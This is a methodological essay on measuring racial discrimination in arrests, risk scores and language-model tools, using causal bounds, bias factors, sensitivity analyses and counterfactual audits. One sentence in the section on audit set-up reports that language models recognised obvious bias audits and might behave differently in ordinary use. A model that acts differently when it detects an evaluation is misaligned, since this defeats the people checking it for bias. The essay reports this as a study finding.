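In the draft, Gaebler and colleagues wrote that their results held whether one person or two made the decisions. They submitted the paper to the journal in October 2020, after the reply, and the published version is more cautious. They say only that it may be possible to apply the framework to a single decider, such as the officer who glimpses a driver and then reads a name on a licence. They also concede that discrimination by a single decider is challenging to measure, particularly in police use of force. Once an officer has begun to deal with someone, it is hard to imagine changing the person's race before the next decision.

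This concession covers the case Knox and colleagues care about most. When an officer stops a man and later uses force, the same suspicion influences both decisions, and no form records it reliably. Gaebler and colleagues have no method for that problem, so the reply remains a valid criticism of studies that estimate bias in police violence from records of stops.

Other parts of the reply concern passages that Gaebler and colleagues later changed. In the draft, they accused Knox and colleagues of a mathematical error and suggested that worries about post-treatment bias might be misplaced. The published paper treats those worries as being about omitted variables. The reply also criticises several successive examples, including one with no hidden cause and another in which race had no effect on the stop. Those two complaints don't apply to the published simulation, which has both biased arrests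 and behaviour that the analyst can't see. Knox and colleagues admitted that they had sometimes called their own assumptions "necessary" in a way that could mislead.

Describing the problem as omitted variables rather than post-treatment bias usefully directs auditors to what the second decider knew. But it can also mislead them into dismissing a missing factor because it is equally common in both racial groups of the general population, when selection on arrest can make it more common in one group than the other among arrested people.

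The two sides also want to measure different things. Knox and colleagues mainly want the total effect of race on people whom police stop. Subset ignorability identifies only the direct effect, so it doesn't help them. Gaebler and colleagues want to know what a particular decision-maker contributes. In their data, prosecutors in the county charged 46% of the 1,637 people arrested for drug possession, at nearly identical rates for black and white arrestees. Yet 62% of the people charged were black, far above the black share of the county's residents. The prosecutors may have treated all arrestees alike and still passed on whatever discrimination there was in the arrests, which a measure of the prosecutors' own contribution leaves out.

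### Scores and judges

Neither side discusses risk scores, but the result for software follows from the definitions. Suppose a tool calculates its output from race, z, and a fixed list of other fields, x:

Y(z, 1) = f(z, x)

If two arrested people have the same x, the tool gives both the output f(w, x) when their files list them as white, and f(b, x) when their files list them as black. Among people with the same x, these potential outputs don't vary, so they can't be related to race. An auditor who has every field therefore has subset ignorability, however biased the arrests were. This also holds for a tool whose output is partly random, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the case.

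An auditor who has only the tool's past outputs still needs overlap, but one who can run the tool does not, because he can calculate f(b, x) − f(w, x) for every file, including the 100 minor cases in the original county that have no white counterpart. Knox and colleagues object that subset ignorability amounts to assuming that race is forgotten and then assigned again after the stop. The objection applies to officers, who don't forget the race of the person they stopped, but not to an auditor who can change the race in a file and run the tool again.

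The auditor needs every field the tool used, as it stood when the tool ran. A charge that was pending then may have been dismissed by the time he downloads the data. Getting every field is often a problem with a commercial score like COMPAS. If he has past scores but not the answers about work and education, the missing answers can bias his comparison, just as the missing reports did in the simulation. The result also covers only the tool's response to race, not the effect of past policing on the other fields.

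When a language model takes the whole police report as input, x is the entire text. Subset ignorability is then easy to satisfy, but overlap is almost impossible because no two reports are the same. Comparing the model's past outputs for different people would require summarising the reports, which would leave out some of the model's input. Running the model again on altered reports avoids the need to summarise.

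A judge usually knows things that the auditor doesn't, such as what defence lawyers said at the Dane County hearings. This can make a difference in the earlier example of a county where officers arrested 100 black people and 20 white people for minor offences. Suppose the evidence was strong in 20 of the 100 minor encounters in each racial group, and officers arrested white people only in those 20. The court file lists the offence as minor but doesn't include the evidence. A judge who ignores race hears the evidence and detains half of the people with strong evidence against them and 10% of the rest.

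The judge detains 10 of the 20 white defendants in minor cases (50%) and 18 of the 100 black defendants (18%). If he also treats both races alike in serious cases, the stratified estimator gives a direct effect of −12 points, although the true effect is zero. The same estimator, applied to the same 320 files, gave the correct effect for the tool. It is wrong about the judge because, although he is not the officer who made the arrests, he heard something that had influenced them and that the auditor never saw.

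Recording the strength of the evidence would fix the bias, but it would also show that some black defendants have no white counterparts. In minor cases with strong evidence, the auditor could compare 20 black defendants with 20 white ones and would correctly find no difference. In minor cases with weak evidence, there are 80 black defendants and no white ones. Overlap therefore fails for a quarter of all the defendants, and nobody can have the judge decide their cases again with only their race changed.

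## Bounds, outside data and sensitivity analysis

An auditor may doubt subset ignorability because a judge or an officer knew something that isn't on file. He can then accept a range of possible effects instead of a single number, bring in data on people police never arrested, or work out how badly an assumption must fail before his conclusion changes. Researchers developed most of the methods below to study police use of force, and tried them on the same data, about five million pedestrian stops that New York police recorded from 2003 to 2013. Nearly all of these methods estimate effects that include the officer's decision to stop or arrest someone, so they are less help with the direct effect of a later decision.

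### A range instead of a number

The naive comparison in the invented county is −10 points. To correct it, an auditor needs r, the share of black arrests that happened only because the person was black. Knox and colleagues show what each value of r implies. For arrested black people, rearranging their bias formula gives an exact answer:

ATT_M=1 = naive comparison + r × (flag rate of arrested white people)

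ATE_M=1, the average total effect among everyone arrested, also covers the 100 white defendants, and past records don't show the rate, A, at which the tool would have flagged them if they had been black. If race is as good as random at the encounter, A is also the flag rate of the black defendants whom officers would have arrested even if they had been white. The overall black flag rate, 50%, is a weighted average of A and the flag rate of people arrested only because they are black. Relative nonseverity means the second rate can't exceed A, so A is at least 50%. A is highest when the second rate is as low as possible, which makes A 50% / (1 − r), capped at 100%.

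| Assumed r | ATT_M=1 | Possible values of A | Possible values of ATE_M=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 points | 50% | −10 points |
| 0.25 | +5 points | 50% to 67% | 0 to +5.6 points |
| 0.5 | +20 points | 50% to 100% | +10 to +26.7 points |
| 0.75 | +35 points | 50% to 100% | +20 to +36.7 points |

The true r is 0.5, and the true ATE_M=1 of +16.7 points lies inside that row's range. But an analyst could learn almost nothing from the arrest files about which row to choose because, as Knox and colleagues point out, any share from zero to just under one could have produced the same records.

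An auditor who can run the tool can narrow the range by changing "white" to "black" in the 100 white files. He then finds that A is 70%, and if r is 0.5, the formula gives exactly +16.7 points. He still has to get r from another source.

### The New York stops

The economist Roland Fryer published a study of police force in 2019 that used the New York stops. He compared how often officers used force on stopped people of different races, controlling for things like precinct, time of day and the civilian's behaviour. Knox and colleagues kept his regression models and added a correction for discrimination in the stops themselves. Their totals for black and Hispanic civilians are:

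| | Naive | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of any force that wouldn't have happened to a white civilian | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| The same, as a share of all 779,894 uses of force | 10% | 39% |
| People handcuffed because of their race | 10,000 | 56,000 |

These are estimates of ATT_M=1, so they include force against people whom officers would not have stopped if they had been white. For ATE_M=1, the method gives narrow ranges. The naive estimate for black civilians is 4 extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, and the corrected range is 16.6 to 19.1. For Hispanic civilians, the naive estimate is 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the corrected range is 13.1 to 15.3.

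Part of the difference from Fryer's published results comes from how he handled milder force, not from selection. When he studied a serious kind of force, he dropped every stop in which officers had used only a milder kind. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of all uses of force. Knox and colleagues put those stops back. This change doesn't affect the totals for force of any kind.

The estimates depend heavily on r, as much as on anything in the police records. The correction accounts for 232,000 of the 307,000 uses of force, and it is proportional to r. If only half as many stops were discriminatory, the total would be about 191,000, or 24% of all force, which is still well above the naive estimate of 10%.

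### Where the estimate of discriminatory stops comes from

Knox and colleagues assume that 32% of black stops and 35% of Hispanic stops were discriminatory. They calculated these shares from a 2007 study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, who compared each racial group's stops with its arrests in the previous year, by precinct and type of crime. This method uses arrests as a proxy for offending, so if black people were stopped more often than their arrests would predict, the excess counts as discriminatory.

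Earlier arrests may themselves reflect discrimination, in which case 32% is too low. The study also used stops from 1998 and 1999, before the period the correction covers, and the reanalysis assumes the same share in every precinct.

A second estimate comes from how often stops succeeded. In a 2016 study, Goel, Rao and Shroff found that New York officers turned up evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of white stops and 2.5% of black stops. Suppose that black stops which would have happened anyway succeeded as often as white stops, and that discriminatory stops never succeeded. The discriminatory share would then be:

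1 − 2.5/3.8 = 34%

The 34% is a minimum, because the share would be higher if some discriminatory stops did find evidence. But the starting assumption could be wrong. Huang and colleagues note that success rates can differ without discrimination when the two groups have different distributions of risk, so tests based on those rates can mislead.

Two very different methods give 32% and at least 34%, which is somewhat reassuring because they don't share the same main weakness. But both infer discrimination from police data, and neither uses data on the people officers chose not to stop.

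### Bounds without an outside estimate

An auditor with no credible value for r can let it take every possible value. Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2026) reach this result through a more general method in *Post-treatment problems*. They study the effect of a treatment on cases that would respond to it in a particular way. In policing, these are the encounters that would end in a stop if the civilian belonged to a minority, including encounters with white civilians that did not end in a stop.

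Their starting point is that the total effect is a weighted average:

total effect = (effect on responders × share of responders) + (effect on the rest × share of the rest)

For example, researchers in Monrovia, Liberia, randomly chose 45 of 93 communities for a community policing programme of town meetings, foot patrols and local watch groups. Because of the programme, residents reported 0.23 fewer incidents of mob violence on average, but many communities never formed a visible watch group. If the programme had no effect in communities of that kind (non-responders), its effect in the others was −0.59. If it reduced incidents among non-responders, but by less than in the others, its effect in the others was between −0.23 and −0.59. The analyst can calculate this range without knowing the exact effect on non-responders, but has to justify the limits placed on it.

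In policing, one of those limits is unusually easy to defend. If an officer wouldn't stop a civilian of either race, there is no stop in which to use force, so race has no effect in that encounter. If officers also never stop people only for being white, the second term in the formula is zero. In the invented county, 20% of black encounters end in arrest and the total effect is 4 points, so the effect on responders is 4 / 0.2 = 20 points. This equals ATT_M=1, as it should when race is as good as randomly assigned.

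That calculation requires a count of encounters. Without one, Hazlett and colleagues show that the effect must lie between two numbers in the records:

naive comparison ≤ effect on responders ≤ rate of the outcome among recorded minority cases

Setting r = 0 in the formula for ATT_M=1 gives the lower limit, and setting r = 1 gives the upper limit. For the invented county, the range is −10 to +50 points, so ATT_M=1 could be positive or negative.

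New York's range is more informative. Officers used force in 17.3% of white stops, 23.3% of black stops and 23.9% of Hispanic stops. The effect is therefore between 6.1 and 23.3 points for black civilians and between 6.7 and 23.9 points for Hispanic civilians. Setting r at 32% for black civilians gives an effect of 11.6 points. These estimates use no control variables, so they rely on the assumption that officers met civilians of each race in similar circumstances. Hazlett and colleagues present the example as a demonstration and warn that a real study would also face unobserved confounding.

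### The bias factor

Zhao and colleagues avoid r altogether by estimating the causal risk ratio. They start from the fact that nobody experiences force without a stop, or gets a flag without an arrest. If race is as good as random among encounters, the risk for each race is:

E[Y(d, M(d))] = E[Y | D = d, M = 1] × Pr(M = 1 | D = d)

In words, this is the flag rate among arrested people multiplied by the chance of arrest. The files contain the first quantity but not the second. Bayes' rule rewrites the chance of arrest as:

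Pr(M = 1 | D = d) = Pr(D = d | M = 1) × Pr(M = 1) / Pr(D = d)

The overall arrest rate, Pr(M = 1), is the same in the formulas for both races, so it cancels when one risk is divided by the other. What remains is:

causal risk ratio = naive risk ratio × bias factor

bias factor = (black arrests / white arrests) / (black encounters / white encounters)

In the invented county, the naive risk ratio is 50% / 60% = 0.83. Officers arrested 200 black people and 100 white people out of equal numbers of encounters, so the bias factor is 2. Multiplying the two gives the correct risk ratio, 1.67.

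The naive ratio for New York implies that black people had a 29% higher risk of force than white people. Zhao and colleagues had no data on whom officers saw, so they tried several proxies for the racial mix of encounters.

| Source of the racial mix | Estimated risk ratio |
|---|---|
| None (naive ratio) | 1.29 |
| Current Population Survey, New York metropolitan area | 13.6 |
| Police-Public Contact Survey, large metropolitan areas | 16.7 |
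| Police-Public Contact Survey, whole country | 32.3 |

Every corrected estimate is above ten, but the estimates differ far more than their confidence intervals would lead readers to expect. The interval for the estimate of 13.6, for example, is only 12.8 to 14.3. It accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the survey covers the wrong population. The estimate of 32.3 isn't a serious one for the city, because the national survey has no local identifiers and New York's stops were therefore compared with the racial mix of the whole United States. Even the estimate of 13.6 is based on an area larger than the five boroughs and on counts of residents rather than encounters.

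In the version of the invented county where commanders sent more patrols to black neighbourhoods, there were half as many black residents as white ones. Using resident counts in place of encounter data makes the bias factor 2 / 0.5 = 4 and the risk ratio 3.3. These values are correct for an audit that starts from the patrol decision, but twice as large as they should be for one that starts when an officer sees someone. A poor substitute for encounter data can therefore change the estimand without the auditor noticing.

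Zhao and colleagues also calculated ratios for each precinct from census data. The corrected ratio was almost always much larger than the naive one, and in several precincts it was above 30. Central Park was one of the exceptions. The census recorded only 25 residents there, and most people an officer meets are visitors. As a check, the researchers assumed that 10% of the people officers encountered in each precinct came from the city as a whole. This moved the most extreme ratios towards the middle.

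The researchers acknowledge that their estimates do not control for visible behaviour and may overstate the effect of race, but they find it highly implausible that this explains such large ratios. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain.

### Counting the people who are present

Census data record where people live, not where they spend their time. Huang and colleagues therefore used anonymous mobile phone data to estimate the racial mix of the people present in each precinct. They measured how the residents of every precinct divide their time across the city, then averaged the racial mix of the precincts that people come from, weighted by those movements.

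Suppose 10% of a precinct's residents are black, and half of the people that police stop there are black. With residents as the benchmark, the bias factor is 1 / (10/90) = 9. Now suppose residents account for 70% of the time people spend in the precinct, and the other 30% is spent by visitors from an area that is 60% black. The population present is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25% black, and the bias factor falls to 1 / (25/75) = 3.

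With census data alone, bias in New York appeared much lower in precincts with more black residents. Adding the phone data made the risk ratio vary much less between precincts, although it was still lower where more than three quarters of residents were black. Some of the geographical pattern in the earlier work therefore came from relying on census data, which counted the wrong population.

The phone data are from 2019, while the stop records end in 2013. Huang and colleagues checked census records of where people lived and worked, and found similar commuting patterns in 2003 and 2019. People can also be in a precinct without being seen by an officer, and the census records can't be used to check for this problem. Someone who spends eight hours in an office counts for more in the phone data than someone who spends one hour on the pavement outside.

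They also compared black civilians across precincts. Force against them was 1.38 times as likely in a precinct with 20% black residents as in one with 80%. The naive comparison, limited to people already stopped, gives the opposite result. This suggests that the difference arises mainly from whom officers stop. The comparison across precincts is less vulnerable to unrecorded differences between black and white civilians, because any difference that is the same across the city cancels out.

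### Two doubtful assumptions at once

The corrections so far rely on treatment ignorability, which fails if officers who are quicker to use force also meet more minority civilians.

Suppose two officers on the same beat each make 1,000 stops. One uses force in 30% of his stops and the other in 10%, whatever the civilian's race. The more forceful officer works on blocks where 58% of the people he meets belong to a minority, compared with 50% for his colleague.

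| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops by the more forceful officer | 580 | 420 |
| Stops by the other officer | 500 | 500 |
| Uses of force | 224 | 176 |
| Rate of force | 20.7% | 19.1% |

The gap is 1.6 points, and none of it comes from discrimination in the use of force.

Leavitt and colleagues developed a sensitivity analysis that covers both this problem and discrimination in stops. It first adds the missing encounters to the data. If officers never stop people only for being white, the missing cases are all white civilians whom officers would have stopped if they had belonged to a minority. Officers used no force on them, so the analyst knows their outcomes and only has to assume how many there were. In the invented county, adding 100 white people with no flag lowers the white flag rate from 60% to 30% and changes the gap from −10 to +20 points.

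The next step is to let the odds of meeting a minority civilian differ between encounters in the same patrol setting, by up to a factor called Γ (gamma). When Γ is 1, the odds are equal. For each larger value, the method finds the unequal odds that would explain away as much of the gap as possible, and tests whether the remaining gap is statistically significant. The analyst has to decide how many encounters there were before this step, because he can't say how they might differ until then.

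They applied this to New York stops of males aged 17 to 26, excluding stops where a dispatcher had sent the officer after a particular suspect. They compared stops only within groups matched on location, season, shift and other details. The raw difference in the rate of force between minority and white civilians was 2.30 percentage points.

| Assumption about stops | Γ at which the result stops being significant |
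|---|---|
| No discrimination | about 1.06 |
| At least 34% of encounters would lead to a stop only for a minority civilian | 1.33 |
| The same, with Γ limited by local census data | 1.36 to 1.37 |

Allowing for discrimination in stops makes the finding only slightly more robust. A factor of 1.37 means that if one encounter has a 50% chance of involving a minority civilian, another in the same setting has a 58% chance, as in the example of the two officers. Assuming still more discrimination in stops doesn't make the finding more robust. In the version without census limits, once Γ reaches about 1.33, the result isn't significant at any assumed level of discrimination in stops.

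The census limits reflect that an officer can choose which blocks to patrol but can't change who lives there. In 77% of encounters, the surrounding blocks differed enough in racial mix to allow odds as unequal as those in the table. This shows only that such differences are possible. They are harder to dismiss, though, because about 80% of stops have no beat recorded and 34% have no sector, so some comparisons cover a whole precinct.

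However, for each Γ, the test assumes the worst case, in which the unequal odds are aligned as closely as possible with the use of force. The alignment is probably weaker in real patrols, so it would generally take a larger Γ to have the same effect.

Leavitt and colleagues warn against reading this fragility as evidence that officers don't discriminate. Beyond the threshold, the range of plausible effects includes zero, but zero is near its lower end, and most of the range corresponds to more force against minority civilians. The assumption that nobody is stopped only for being white accounts for some of this asymmetry, because it rules out large negative effects. The warning still holds, because failing to exclude zero doesn't show that the effect is zero.

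The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If officers in similar settings are equally likely to meet minority civilians, the gap reflects how officers respond to them, and training or individual discipline may help. If forceful officers meet more minority civilians, a department should look at deployment and where those officers choose to patrol.

### Observing the stage before the arrest

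Researchers can avoid making assumptions about the missing encounters by looking for situations in which race had little chance to influence who entered the data. In 2006, Grogger and Ridgeway proposed a test for traffic stops based on this idea, known as the veil of darkness. Officers can see a driver's race less easily after dark, so if race affects whom they stop, the racial mix of stopped drivers should change.

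Zhao and colleagues suggest using night-time stops to estimate the bias factor. Suppose police stop 200 black and 100 white drivers by day, and 100 of each by night. If the night figures match the true mix of drivers, the bias factor for daytime stops is 2. This requires the mix of drivers on the road to be the same by day and by night, which is doubtful if black and white residents work different shifts. Comparing stops at the same clock time in summer and winter would help. Street lighting can also let officers see some drivers' race at night, which makes the day and night figures too similar.

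A 2018 study by West used police responses to traffic accidents. Drivers don't choose when to crash and officers don't choose who crashes, so West argued that whether the responding officer is of the same race as the driver is close to random. Researchers can then compare how officers of different races treat similar drivers. The design measures the effect of matching the officer's race to the driver's, which isn't quite the effect of the driver's race, so it would show no effect if all officers were equally harsh on black drivers.

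Both designs have a further limit for an audit of risk scores. Darkness may hide a driver's race before a stop, but at both stops and crashes the officer sees the driver before deciding on an arrest. An auditor who kept only people arrested after crashes or night-time stops would still be selecting on an arrest that race could have influenced. To avoid this, the auditor would have to follow every stopped driver or every crash, including those that ended without an arrest.

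Knox and colleagues propose a more complete design that uses highway speed cameras. Researchers would take a random sample of passing cars, note the driver's apparent race and the car's speed and condition, and use number plates to find out which cars police stopped and what happened next. The cameras supply the missing count of encounters. With that count, the total effect is a simple subtraction, which in the invented county would be:

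(50% × 20%) − (60% × 10%) = 10% − 6% = 4 points

The cameras would also reveal r, and therefore ATT_M=1. But ATE_M=1 would still be known only to within a range, and estimating the direct effect would still require information about each officer's state of mind.

### What a risk-score auditor would need

For a tool that the auditor can run, the direct effect requires none of these methods, because he can change the race in each file. They become useful when he wants to know how arrests and scores together affect people of each race. In every case he needs the arrest files, with race and the tool's output, plus the following:

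| Method | What it estimates | Additional data |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds with an assumed r | ATT_M=1 and a range for ATE_M=1 | A separate estimate of the share of black arrests that depend on race |
| Bounds from records alone | A range for the effect on people officers would arrest if black | None, or counts of encounters by race for an exact figure |
| Bias factor | Causal risk ratio | Racial mix of the people officers see |
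| Bias factor with phone data | Causal risk ratio for each area | Place of arrest, residents by race, and movement between areas |
| Joint sensitivity analysis | Effect among encounters that could end in arrest | Patrol area, time and officer details, an assumed number of missing encounters, and local census data |
| Night-time stops | Bias factor for traffic stops | Time and light conditions for all stops, with links to arrests and scores |
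| Crash responses | Effect of the officer and driver being of the same race | All crashes, the race of officer and driver, and any arrest and score that followed |
| Speed cameras | Total effect and ATT_M=1 | A sample of passing cars, with links to stops, arrests and scores |

The outcome also has to be zero for anyone who isn't arrested. "Flagged as high risk" and "detained before trial" meet this condition. The PSA's 1-to-6 scale doesn't, because a person who was never arrested has no score. The auditor would have to choose a cut-off first.

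He also cannot simply use the New York estimate of r. The 32% describes pedestrian stops, not arrests, and the policy behind those stops has since changed so much that recorded stops fell from more than 500,000 in 2012 to roughly 45,000 in 2014. He could imitate the success-rate method by comparing how often arrests of black and white people lead to charges, but prosecutors may treat the two groups differently, and the estimate would then reflect their decisions as well as those of the police.

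## Criminal history as an input: direct and indirect effects on the score

An auditor can change one entry in a saved file, such as the person's race, then rerun the tool and compare the two results. This shows exactly how the tool responds to that entry. But the auditor can't rerun an arrest with a person of another race, so the criminal record in the file stays the same, even if the person's race helped to produce it.

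### The direct effect on the score

Write a tool's output as f(z, h, v), where z is the race listed in the file, h is the criminal history and v is everything else the tool reads. The direct effect on the score is the average over all files of:

f(b, h, v) − f(w, h, v)

If race isn't an input, as with the PSA, both terms are the same calculation and the difference is zero for every possible file.

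A zero effect is harder to guarantee for a tool that reads text, because v may contain signals of race such as a name or a way of speaking. A California law shows how hard these signals are to remove. It requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a police report without names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) built bc2, a program that redacts these reports with a language model, and tested it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. Prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

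The study measured how well a statistical model could rank arrestees in the same county by how likely they were to be non-white, using information from 1,445 reports. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Information available | Result |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.82 |
| After removing what the law requires | 0.70 |
| After also removing locations, hairstyle and eye colour, as bc2 does | 0.63 |
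| Only county demographics, alleged offences and basic features of the report | 0.53 |

These figures assume perfect redaction, but in a separate test, 3.3% of the redacted reports still contained something the law says to remove. Walia and colleagues also argue for keeping some signals, such as a victim's exact words in African-American Vernacular English (AAVE), because the prosecutor may need them. Justice-system history also survives redaction. A language model could therefore respond to race in a redacted report, although the test doesn't show that any model does.

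### Altered case files and language models

In the most direct recent test on criminal cases, *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gave 11 language models pairs of short case descriptions that differed only in the person's name or stated demographics. In one pair, a 28-year-old accountant with a clean record has two grams of marijuana and is named either James Smith or Jamal Washington. The model has to recommend a diversion programme, probation or prison.

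The recommendation changed in 3.7% of the criminal-justice pairs (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 9.1%). Trivial edits, such as different punctuation or a synonym, changed about 5% of decisions across all the subjects tested, so 3.7% is no larger than the noise.

Basu and Chakraborty then built 200 pairs from real charges, ages and prior records in ProPublica's COMPAS data. They tested one model, GPT-5.2, and its decision changed in 7.5% of the pairs. The interval, 4.6% to 12.0%, includes the 5% noise rate.

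These percentages are flip rates, not direct effects, because they count changes in either direction. In the COMPAS test, 7.5% is 15 pairs. If all 15 decisions were harsher for the black defendant, the direct effect on the chance of a harsher decision would be 7.5 percentage points. If eight were harsher and seven more lenient, it would be 0.5 percentage points. An audit should also report the direction of the changes, and run each version several times to separate the effect of the name from the model's randomness.

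*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used Chinese criminal judgments to measure the direction in which changing a fact shifts the prison term a model recommends. The study started with 1,100 documents and changed one of 65 facts at a time, including the defendant's sex and ethnicity and the judge's age. It then compared the recommended terms for different versions of the same case. With 96 comparisons per model and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results. Of the 15 models tested at the least random setting, 14 had significantly more.

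That result covers all 65 facts together, so it isn't an estimate of ethnic bias. The models' sentences were also inaccurate, differing from the real ones by an average of about 65 months. But the more accurate models showed more bias, as one would expect if they were learning patterns from real courts.

Race can also affect a tool used before any arrest. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on emergency calls in English and Mandarin, with and without a description of the suspect as a black man. Three of the five scenarios showed no overall effect. In English, the description slightly raised the urgency of a call about an aggressive drunk outside a bar, while another scenario showed an effect in the opposite direction. Averaging all five scenarios would hide both effects. If dispatchers relied on such a tool, it could influence who later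 appears in the arrest data.

Tests that change dialect find more consistent effects, though mostly outside criminal cases. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated AAVE as less professional in tone than Standard American English, and 18 rated it as more toxic. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets that said the same thing in each dialect. Three older models generally rated the AAVE tweets as less intelligent and more aggressive, and the gap grew when both tweets were presented together. An auditor who changes only names could miss this effect in a file that quotes a defendant's speech.

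The set-up of a test can also affect its result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for multiple testing. To check that their method could detect an effect, they planted artificial disparities and recovered them at about the right size. But the models nearly always recognised obvious audits, so a model that passes one might behave differently in ordinary use.

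One way to reduce the influence of names is to have the language model only fill in a fixed list of facts and let a simple rule make the decision. Basu and Chakraborty tried this and found fewer flips in seven of nine models, though GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2% across all types of edit. For criminal cases, their list contains type of charge, severity, strength of the evidence and prior record. Even if the model extracts all four perfectly, race can still affect the decision through the prior record.

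### Prior arrests as a mediator

Suppose two people have each committed two offences. One belongs to a heavily policed racial group and has a 0.5 chance of arrest for each offence. The other belongs to a lightly policed group and has a 0.25 chance. A tool gives everyone two points plus three points for each prior arrest.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of arrest per offence | 0.5 | 0.25 |
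| Expected prior arrests | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected score | 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 | 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 |

Race has no direct effect, because the tool doesn't use it. Changing the race in either file would leave the score as it was. The whole difference of 1.5 points is an indirect effect, which runs through the mediator:

race → chance of arrest → prior arrests → score

Some audits leave out this effect by design. The audit in Barach (2026), *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, changes a tool's protected inputs and holds its "merit" inputs fixed. Barach developed the method for hiring but also tested it on the COMPAS data, treating race as protected and the number of prior offences as merit. Applied to the tool in the table, this audit would report no bias in any individual decision.

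Barach found that correcting the decisions his method flagged narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because the merit inputs were still correlated with the protected inputs. Calling an input "merit" is a judgement about which effects of race are acceptable, and the calculation can't justify that judgement.

### Comparing people with the same record

An auditor who can't run the tool may compare people with the same number of prior arrests. This removes the indirect effect, which is fine if the auditor only wants the direct effect. But policing and conduct both affect the number of prior arrests, so it is a collider, and holding it constant can create a difference in conduct between the groups where there was none.

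Suppose half of each group has committed one offence and the other half has committed four, with the same arrest chances as before. In the heavily policed group, someone with one offence has a 0.5 chance of having exactly one prior arrest, and someone with four offences has a 4 × 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.25 chance. People with four offences therefore make up 0.25 / 0.75 = 33% of those in that group with one prior arrest. In the lightly policed group, the corresponding chances are 0.25 and 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ = 0.42, so people with four offences make up 63% of those with one prior arrest.

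| Prior arrests | Frequent offenders, heavily policed group | Frequent offenders, lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 63% |
| 2 or more | 100% | 100% |

A person who is less likely to be arrested for any given offense has usually committed more offenses to acquire the same record. This doesn't distort an audit of a tool that uses only prior arrests, because everyone with the same number of prior arrests gets the same score. It matters if the tool also uses an input that is related to conduct and that the auditor can't see.

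Suppose the tool adds three points when someone's interview answers indicate frequent offending. Among people with one prior arrest, this rule adds an average of 1 point in the heavily policed group and 1.9 points in the other. An auditor without the interview answers would conclude that the tool favours the heavily policed group by almost a point, although it gives people with identical files the same score. With the answers, subset ignorability would hold, and the auditor would correctly find no direct effect.

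The same difficulty affects studies of COMPAS. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* concludes that race causes higher scores. After controlling for factors including criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, it reports that black people receive scores 12% to 19% higher than the rest of the population, and Hispanic people 5% to 9% higher. Its three methods are reweighting the groups to make them comparable, matching similar people, and using machine learning to find comparable cases.

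That conclusion needs care, because race isn't an input to COMPAS, and the direct effect would be zero if all the actual inputs were held fixed. The remaining gap has to come from inputs that the study lacked or measured only roughly. One possibility is age at first arrest, which heavier policing could lower. The gap would then be partly another indirect effect of policing. Using three methods doesn't solve this problem, because they can all balance only what is in the data.

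Controlling for criminal history also removes any effect race had through recorded priors. The estimate of 12% to 19% could therefore be too high for the direct effect and too low for the total effect.

### Which paths count as discrimination?

Race can influence a score along several paths, so one direct and one indirect effect may not be enough. A path-specific effect measures how the score changes when race is changed along some of these paths and left unchanged along the others. Suppose the tool in the first example also adds two points for people without a steady job. Because employers discriminate, 40% of the heavily policed group lack a steady job, compared with 25% of the other group. Assume that having a steady job doesn't affect the chance of arrest.

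| Path | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| race → score | 0 |
| race → prior arrests → score | +1.5 |
| race → employment → score | 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = +0.3 |
| All paths | +1.8 |

Auditors who agree on every number in the table can still report different totals, depending on which effects they count. An auditor who objects only to unequal policing would report 1.5 points, one who also objects to the employment path would report 1.8, and one who regards the inputs as legitimate would report zero.

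In practice the second row is hard to calculate. The same average records, 1 and 0.5 prior arrests, would result if everyone had a 0.25 chance of arrest for each offence and the two groups had committed four and two offences per person. Court files contain arrests but not undetected offences. An auditor needs outside evidence to separate the effect of policing from the effect of conduct, because both affect the score through the recorded number of prior arrests.

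Several definitions of fairness depend on these paths. Kilbertus and co-authors (2017) asked auditors to label a variable as "resolving" if race influences it in a way the auditor accepts as non-discriminatory. A score shows unresolved discrimination if any path from race to the score avoids all resolving variables. In the example, labelling both prior arrests and employment as resolving would clear the tool of unresolved discrimination.

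They define proxy discrimination differently. The auditor labels a variable a proxy for race and asks whether setting it to different values would change the distribution of scores, which avoids having to imagine changing a person's race. Suppose the difference in arrest chances comes entirely from neighbourhood, and the auditor treats neighbourhood as a proxy. Moving a person with two offences to the heavily policed neighbourhood raises the expected score from 3.5 to 5, so the tool fails this test.

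Subtracting 1.5 points from the scores of people in that neighbourhood would make the averages equal again for people with two offences, though the definition strictly requires the whole distribution to match. But neighbourhood would then be an input, so cancelling an indirect effect may require adding a direct one. An auditor who changed only the neighbourhood in a file would find a 1.5-point advantage for people from the heavily policed area, whereas the original tool would have passed that test.

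Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and co-authors proposed in the same year, is a stricter standard. It requires a person's score to be the same in a world where their race, and everything race affects, were different. The tool in the first table fails because the same two offences lead to an expected score of 5 in one world and 3.5 in the other. In its basic form, the definition treats every path from race as unfair, including the one through employment.

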